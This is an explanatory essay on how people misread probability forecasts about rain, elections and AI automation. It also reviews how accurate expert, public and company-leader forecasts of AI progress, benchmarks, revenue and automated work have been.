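Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a "30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" means. They offered three readings: rain in 30 per cent of the region, rain for 30 per cent of the time, or rain on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. People who chose either of the other two were treating rain as certain and the 30 per cent as a measure of how widely or how long it would fall.

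About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days, roughly a quarter chose the time and a few chose the region. In each of the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose the days, and the time was the most popular answer. When asked for the least appropriate reading, respondents in every European city most often picked the days, the correct answer, which one person in Milan called "most absurd."

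People were probably less confused than these results suggest. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, many said there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain, which is right but wasn't among the options. "Days like tomorrow" is also an odd phrase to someone thinking about one particular day.

But other answers were plainly wrong. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A reader who made the same mistake with a 30 per cent chance that AI will automate half of work would think that 30 per cent of experts expect it to. Some people in Amsterdam took the percentage for the amount of rain. A woman in Athens did much better, saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

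Practice seems to help only a little. New Yorkers had seen probability forecasts in the media since 1965, but among the European cities, longer exposure was not associated with better understanding. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the "days" answer (a correlation of 0.2, or about 4 per cent of the variation). Official explanations didn't always help. The Dutch weather service's website explained a chance of 30 to 70 per cent as rain "in some places".

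A misunderstanding like this can last for years without anyone noticing. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 per cent of their sexual encounters. He found this out only after he changed his wording and thought to ask.

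Later work on rain found the same errors. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues found many people take a 20 per cent chance of rain to mean rain over 20 per cent of the area or for 20 per cent of the time. A 1980 study may be the most relevant to AI. Its 79 participants, mostly college students in Oregon, understood probabilities well enough, but most misunderstood the event being forecast, and the automation of half of economically valuable work is a far more complicated event than rain.

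### A chance of winning and a share of the vote

Election forecasts are more like automation forecasts, because they also involve a share and a threshold. A candidate in a two-person race wins with more than half of the votes, so the chance of winning is an exceedance probability. If a forecaster's belief about the candidate's vote share follows a bell curve with a mean of 55 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the chance of winning is about 87 per cent. A newspaper can print either the 55 or the 87, and readers have to notice which one it is.

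In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Each participant saw the candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning or both, chosen at random. Participants then estimated both the vote share and the chance of winning.

Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, did something similar with real forecasts. In the months before the 2016 US presidential election, they showed 1,244 people the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's estimate of either Hillary Clinton's chance of winning or her share of the vote, and asked them to guess the site's other number.

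| Experiment | What people saw | What they estimated | Average estimate | Forecaster's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | 87% chance of winning | Share of the vote | 64.6% | 55% |
| Westwood and colleagues | 55% of the vote | Chance of winning | 59.6% | 87% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 75% chance of winning (average) | Share of the vote | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 52.7% of the vote (average) | Chance of winning | 59.3% | 74.1% |

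People who saw an election forecast as a candidate's chance of winning expected a landslide, while people who saw a forecast from the same polls as a share of the vote expected a nearly even race.

Some of this comes from confusing a vote share with a probability. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6 per cent estimated a vote share within one point of it, for example by taking an 87 per cent chance to mean 87 per cent of the vote. Only 0.6 per cent of those who saw just the vote share gave a number that high or low. Westwood and colleagues conclude that roughly one person in ten mixes the two up. They also found that 38 per cent of participants gave identical answers for the share and the chance, but this is weaker evidence of confusion, because 17 per cent of participants answered 50 to both and may just have been unsure.

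The mix-up can explain only part of the difference. If 8.6 per cent of people had answered 87 and everyone else had answered 56.5, the average among those who saw the vote share, the overall average would have been about 59 per cent. The actual figure was 64.6, so about two thirds of the exaggeration must have come from people who knew that a chance isn't a share but misjudged how the two are related.

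#### Were they really wrong?

Readers can't work out the expected vote share from a single probability, as the example of the imaginary forecasters A and B showed. An 87 per cent chance of winning would fit an expected vote share of 64.6 per cent if the standard deviation were 13 points. That spread is much too wide for a forecast based on many polls, but participants may not have known this.

The two formats in Westwood and colleagues' study weren't strictly equivalent either. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points. Taken literally, 55 per cent plus or minus two would make victory almost certain, rather than 87 per cent likely. But the margin of error had no effect on people's answers.

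Urminsky and colleagues dealt with the missing information by using a jar of 99 marbles, some red and some green, with every possible number of reds equally likely. A statistician drew 20 marbles, returning each one before drawing the next, and used the result to calculate two forecasts: the chance that most of the marbles in the jar were red, and the expected margin of reds over greens. If 12 of the 20 were red, for example, the chance was 81 per cent and the expected margin was 18 marbles.

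The 197 participants saw either the margin or the chance, but not the draws, and estimated the other. They could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. The description gave enough information to calculate the exact answer, though few people could do so in their heads. In all four versions, those who saw the margin underestimated the chance, and those who saw the chance overestimated the margin.

The effect has held up well. *High Chances and Close Margins* (Shen and Urminsky, 2019), a later version of the work, reports five studies with 2,486 people and nine replications with another 2,420.

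The same mistake would work in the opposite direction for a forecast below 50 per cent. B expects AI to automate 45 per cent of work, but someone who hears only that B gives a 30 per cent chance of reaching half might think B expects AI to fall far short. The exaggeration may be smaller here, since Westwood and colleagues found a weaker effect for candidates who were behind.

### Why a forecast about AI should be harder to read

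These experiments were about weather, politics, sport and marbles, so applying their results to AI is an inference. But people would probably find a compound forecast about AI more confusing than any forecast in the experiments.

One reason is that most readers want to know how much work AI will automate, and the sentence doesn't give an expected amount. The 30 per cent is a probability and the half is a threshold, but a reader looking for an expected amount has only those two numbers to choose from. In the election experiment, it helped to show people the expected vote share alongside the chance of winning, and only 2.1 per cent of those who saw both gave the chance of winning as the vote share. The example forecast has no equivalent of the expected vote share.

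Misreadings of AI forecasts are also believable, which makes them harder to notice. A reader who wrongly concludes from a forecast that a Senate candidate will get 87 per cent of the vote may well notice the mistake, because such results are rare. But "AI will automate 30 per cent of work by 2030" sounds like a reasonable expert forecast.

Readers can't learn from experience how to interpret a forecast about AI and work in 2030, because there will be only one result and most people will never have seen how a similar forecast turned out. People who check the forecast every evening and the weather every morning can learn roughly how often it rains after a 30 per cent forecast. Westwood and colleagues point out that people know what to do about a 35 per cent chance of rain, but that elections are too rare for a 35 per cent chance of victory to mean much to them.

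Few people have a clear idea of what 100 per cent of economically valuable work would be, whereas everybody knows what 100 per cent of the votes is. Researchers who try to measure such work disagree about whether to count tasks, hours or wages.

Misreading a rain forecast does very little harm. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' survey, respondents who thought the percentage referred to days said they would take an umbrella at a 55.9 per cent chance of rain, on average, compared with 53.5 per cent for those who thought it referred to time and 50.6 per cent for those who thought it referred to the region. Misreading a forecast about work could matter much more. A government that thinks AI will certainly automate 30 per cent of work might set up a retraining programme of a fixed size. If it understood instead that there is a 30 per cent chance of AI automating half of work or more, it would have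 more reason to prepare a plan it could expand quickly.

### Do forecasts change what people do?

The format of a forecast can affect decisions when money is at stake. Westwood and colleagues ran a voting game with 1,171 people, who started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round, a player could pay $1 to vote for their team, and gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw their team's expected share of the vote and its chance of winning. They were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote when that chance was 20 points from even, and 6.9 points less likely when it was 40 points from even.

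The expected vote share had no detectable effect, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding one because shares varied only from 40 to 60 per cent, while chances of winning varied from 1 to 90 per cent. The two estimated effects per percentage point were similar, but the estimate for vote share was far less precise.

Urminsky and colleagues found a comparable effect in basketball betting. They gave people $5 to bet on a real game, though only lottery winners would receive the money. One team was a strong favourite, and people who saw its 91 per cent chance of winning bet $2.39 more on it than on its opponent. Those who saw a forecast that it would win by 14 points bet $1.62 more. In a closer game, the format made no clear difference. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports the betting effect at every level of familiarity with basketball.

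Intentions to vote were much harder to shift. Four days before the 2016 election, Urminsky and colleagues asked 226 people how good or bad the latest forecast was. People who saw Clinton's chance of winning gave more extreme answers than those who saw her expected lead, but they were no more or less likely to say they would vote. In Westwood and colleagues' imaginary Senate race, about 93 per cent said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Saying you will vote costs nothing, so a survey can easily miss an effect that appears once people have to pay to vote.

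#### An experiment with AI timelines

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond to forecasts about AI and jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth, a control group, read no timeline.

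Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) compared three groups, each shown a different AI timeline, with a control group shown none. According to the abstract, people shown earlier dates were generally no more concerned about job loss, and no more supportive of any of the policies studied, than people shown later ones. The three groups together were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

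Oddly, the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself was 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a date two years away. That could be right, but with three dates and a long list of questions, one result like this could also appear by chance. It also doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because an effect can fall just above the line for statistical significance in one group and just below it in another. (The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with the abstract.)

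Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The experiment supports this only for large changes of mind. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{610} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{610}} \approx 0.056$$

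or 5.6 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a ten-point rise in support for a basic income, but it would usually have missed a rise of three points. (Questions with more than two answers would give a somewhat different figure.)

Even a true effect of zero could have several explanations. Some participants may not have believed the text. Others may have believed it and still opposed a basic income, because their opinion of it depends on their views on taxes and welfare rather than on when AI arrives. Many had presumably heard similar warnings before, in which case one more short text would add little.

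The texts also gave only a year, with no probability and no share of work. So the experiment can't show whether people would react differently to a 30 per cent chance than to a 60 per cent chance, or whether they would notice the difference between half of work and nine tenths of it. It also has the same weakness as the surveys about voting, because the groups answered questions without having to give anything up.

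### What people already expect

People who read a forecast about AI usually have their own expectations, which recent surveys have tried to measure. The surveys' questions differ so much that their results are easy to misread when compared.

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The note by Sacher and colleagues gives the main results, and 박's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds some details. On average, employed US adults expected AI to be able to do 28 per cent of their working hours by 2030, compared with 75 per cent among Anthropic's staff.

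The survey asked people how much of their own job AI could do by 2030, not how much it would do. The average answer was 28 per cent. Because the survey covers people in every kind of work, this is also a rough public estimate of the share of all US working hours that AI could do by then, and it is well below half. But the survey didn't ask how sure people were, so we can't tell what chance the public would give to automating half of work.

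An average of 28 per cent is also compatible with very different expectations among workers. By Markov's inequality, up to 56 per cent of them (28 divided by 50) could expect AI to be able to do at least half of their own work.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about how fast it will improve. Among US adults, 39 per cent expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of staff. The gap may be wider, because the researchers left out people who answered "don't know". Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public gave that answer, depending on the question, and counting them lowers the share of US adults who expected such a discovery to between 31 and 34 per cent. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

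US adults and Anthropic's staff had similar ideas about what capable AI would do to jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups differed mainly over how capable AI will be, whereas Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about its effects. Anthropic's staff probably expect more of AI because they see it do far more. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of staff.

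Anthropic also fed the answers into an economic model, which gave median growth rates for 2030 of 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for its staff. Respondents answered questions about AI's abilities, how widely people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much time it saves and how long it takes to find a new job, and the model calculated growth from their answers. It would therefore be wrong to report that Americans expect growth of 5.4 per cent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the typical respondent's answers more carefully, as implying an economy about 10 per cent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment of around 5 per cent.

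The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it leaves out anyone who doesn't use the internet. The answers were fairly stable when the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September. The implied growth rate was 5.6 per cent, and the largest change was in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery, which rose from 39 to 44 per cent.

Surveying people who already use AI produces far higher numbers. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports on another Anthropic survey. The first "half" in its headline is a share of users, and the second is a share of each user's work. The headline also describes the present, whereas the 28 per cent is an expectation for 2030. Claude's users are hardly typical workers, since people whose jobs suit AI have more reason to use it.

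#### A yes-or-no question in Sweden

In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked Swedes whether AI will lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in 2024, and 1,026 responded. Of these, 28.4 per cent said yes. About 5 per cent expected it within five years, and another 8 per cent within six to ten.

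The 28.4 per cent is a share of people, not the probability that the public gives the event. Respondents could answer only "will" or "will not", and someone who saw a 30 per cent chance would sensibly have chosen "will not". The same result could therefore come from a population in which most people thought the event quite possible. In their table of dates, the researchers put everyone who said "will not" under "never", which makes these people seem much more certain than their answers could show.

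The word "jobs" may have lowered the figure too. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question resembles the one about full automation of labour, for which AI researchers gave much later dates than for the one about tasks. Swedes were more likely to predict "superintelligent machines beyond human control" (33.9 per cent) than machines that could do every job. A superintelligent machine would presumably be at least as good as people at every job, so these answers seem inconsistent unless respondents were thinking of jobs such as nursing that need a body or a human touch.

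More people, 40.9 per cent, expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment. This is consistent with the lower figure for all jobs, because AI could put many people out of work without being able to do every job.

#### The public in LEAP

LEAP allows a more direct comparison because the public answers the same questions as the experts and superforecasters. In the eighth round, respondents forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The median member of the public expected 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

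The median superforecaster expected an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. As in Anthropic's survey, people roughly agreed about the near future but disagreed about the pace after that.

The public's two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from April's record of an hour and a half to 3 hours by December means adding an hour and a half in about eight months. Even at that constant rate, AI would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029. The experts' 2030 is also later than a constant rate would imply from their own December forecast, but by only a year or two. These are medians from separate questions, so few people may hold both views. Members of the public had the current record in front of them when they forecast the end of the year. It was less useful for forecasting a more distant date, and many may have chosen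 a year that felt far enough away.

In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a higher chance than any other group did. This may reflect how people use percentages more than optimism about AI. Someone with no firm view of three scenarios might give each about a third, which would raise the figure for the least likely one. In a study by Westwood and colleagues, people who had just read that a candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning put the chance at 70 per cent on average, a similar shift towards the middle.

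## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

AI's abilities have mostly improved faster than experts expected. Since 2022, experts have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, as well as AI companies' revenue, while some company leaders and other optimists have expected too much. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of the share of work AI will automate.

### What would count against a 30 per cent forecast

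Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will automate half of work by 2030, and another gives 60 per cent. If it happens, the second forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability that the first did. If it doesn't, the first gave the outcome 1.75 times the probability that the second did (70 divided by 40). Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should end up favouring one by 2 to 1 at most, so the outcome is very weak evidence about which forecaster to trust.

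Many forecasts together are a much better test of calibration. Out of 100 unrelated events that each have a 30 per cent chance, the number that happen has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$$

so a well-calibrated forecaster will see between 21 and 39 of them happen about 95 per cent of the time. If 55 happened, the forecaster's 30 per cent was clearly too low.

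Good calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster could say "30 per cent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

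$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A 30 per cent forecast scores $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$ if the event happens and $(0.3 - 0)^2 = 0.09$ if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who knows something should average less than that. (Some researchers use a version that doubles every score.)

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If somebody believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$, the score they should expect is

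$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A person who believes 30 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 10 per cent to sound sceptical, they expect 0.25.

Forecasts about AI are hard to check even in large numbers, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If developers find a better way to train models, scores in mathematics and programming go up at the same time, and revenue probably follows. If every pair of events has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts with the same probability are worth only

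$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones as a test of calibration. With 100 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. A well-calibrated forecaster who said "30 per cent" a hundred times could then easily see 55 of the events happen.

### Too slow in 2022 and again in 2025

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters gave low odds to an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

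According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

These four misses are probably closer to one mistake than to four, because anyone who didn't foresee how good language models would become was likely to get all of them wrong. But LEAP's panellists knew about ChatGPT when they started forecasting in 2025, and they also underestimated the pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that only 23 per cent of experts had a median forecast of 90 per cent or more. By September 2026 the best score was already 94 per cent,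 according to Todd.

A programming forecast went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The test was small, though. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while earlier models had solved three between them.

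### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely did much better when they forecast only a year ahead. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of these people were recruited through social media and an AI newsletter.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
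| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were about right, except for Cybench. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. About two thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's figures, so they had useful information that the others lacked.

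The forecasters predicted only about half the true revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting point. It listed annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, but the figure was around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly 40 per cent of the error. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in a year, which few people expected.

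But forecasters overestimated how much public attention AI would get. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make it a major public concern, but it barely registered in the polls. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply picked a small round number.

The survey also asked for probabilities, including one of exactly 30 per cent. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models in several areas, and the median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65 per cent that the one for model autonomy would do the same, and 30 per cent that the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is

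$$\frac{0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49}{3} \approx 0.26$$

slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the 30 per cent forecast. Three related questions can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, and OpenAI decided the outcomes itself. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome at all, because OpenAI dropped that category.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that a forecaster is right about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, because people can agree about next year's scores and disagree completely about how much those scores matter. The AI Futures Project notes that, taken naively, the good benchmark forecasts suggest that AI is on course to reach that level in 2030, the median date among the same forecasters. But those who expected it after 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year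 of benchmark results couldn't show which of them was right about the date.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. LEAP's median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60 per cent, with a quarter of experts giving less than 30 per cent and another quarter more than 81 per cent.

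It happened in 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step using several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had already released an AI solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move.

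The median expert's 10 per cent forecast scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score. A 50 per cent forecast would have scored 0.25, and the result was five times as likely under that forecast as under the median expert's. That is stronger evidence than the outcome of a 30 per cent forecast can give, but events with a 10 per cent chance do sometimes happen. The second solution adds little evidence, because whatever made AI good enough to solve one problem probably helped it solve the other.

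Other groups were just as surprised. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance by December 2027, because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having a new idea. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

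### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task AI can complete by timing skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and having AI models try the same ones. It estimates the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time (or 50 per cent, for a more generous figure). LEAP's median expert expected the best 80 per cent figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours by early May.

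The experts' forecast now looks too low by a factor of somewhere between two and eight. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's latest results. If the length doubled at that rate from early May, it would be about 14 hours by the end of December. Todd thought in October that his own forecast of 6 hours was on track. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates 26.7 hours for the start of September by converting an index of other benchmark scores into METR's hours.

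METR itself finds long tasks difficult to measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is probably for tasks the models complete 50 per cent of the time, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecast.

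METR's time horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time hardly changed. This matters to anyone who wants to know what AI can do in a working day, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong, because forecasters were predicting the number METR would publish.

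Forecasters had a better reason to expect slower growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even so, progress didn't slow down once AI could do half-hour tasks.

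### Were the company leaders right?

Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

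The people with the best forecasting records did worst. They earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions, where it usually helps to assume that things will change less than the news suggests. That habit would have led them to underestimate AI's progress when it sped up. Todd describes making a similar mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

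Todd's rule is that what company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18. This standard is generous, since it counts a prediction as nearly right even if the event took three times as long as predicted. Many of the leaders' statements are also too vague to score. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon", which is hard to prove wrong because it sets no deadline.

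The rule also comes from a period when AI improved unusually fast. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), part of a site that records public predictions, lists an older failure. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a scientist who pioneered modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Both predictions were about AI taking over a whole occupation, so they resemble forecasts of automated work more than a benchmark score does.

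It is too early to judge most of the leaders' predictions about human-level AI. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away. Todd's rule allows for shorter predictions to take up to three times as long. Applying it to Hassabis's estimate gives a range of late 2028 to late 2035, but nothing in the record shows that the rule works over periods of years.

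#### Optimists outside the companies

Some independent forecasters were also too early. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour tasks half of the time by August. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had the same success rate on tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, but there was no large jump.

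The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year's progress in the scenario took about 18 months. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

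By November they had become more optimistic again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount reached five months later in the scenario. This conclusion relied on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Such an uncertain estimate for a single company is a weak basis for moving a forecast by a year or more. The uncertainty also means it is too early to declare *AI 2027* right or wrong.

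Todd's ranking is probably right for benchmarks and revenue between early 2025 and late 2026, but it is much weaker evidence that company leaders will be right about the 2030s. They know about unreleased models before anyone else, which should help them most with predictions a few months ahead. They also gain from sounding optimistic, however far ahead they are predicting.

### From benchmarks to shares of work

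Only one of LEAP's forecasts about work has come due. Its panellists mostly expected generative AI to assist 4 per cent of US work hours at the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 per cent. The forecast was below that figure, but the panellists may still have expected faster growth than there was. The survey had given them a starting figure of 2 per cent, so a panellist who answered 4 was predicting that use would double. Researchers later revised the starting figure to 4.1 per cent, and doubling from there would have given 8.2 per cent.

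That forecast was about assistance, and there is no agreed measure of the share of work that AI has automated. The closest available checks are economic. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. However, many of them had expected progress on FrontierMath to come years later than it did.

Part of the explanation is that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers can train a model on millions of such problems by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,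 Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR gives similar reasons why a model that can complete eight-hour tasks couldn't automate every job. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and mostly involve software, and the people it times are new to the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would.

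Naam tries to measure the difference with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model that could manage ten-hour tasks on a benchmark would manage only real tasks of about 18 minutes. The true gap may be smaller, because some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam acknowledges. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could have reached 80 per cent.

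The best evidence on the other side is that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even the optimists expected. Customers presumably wouldn't pay so much for something they found useless. This counts against the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, who thinks models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics do. But revenue can't be converted into a share of work, because a firm might pay for AI that replaces a clerk, helps a lawyer write faster or produces software that nobody would have paid a person to write.

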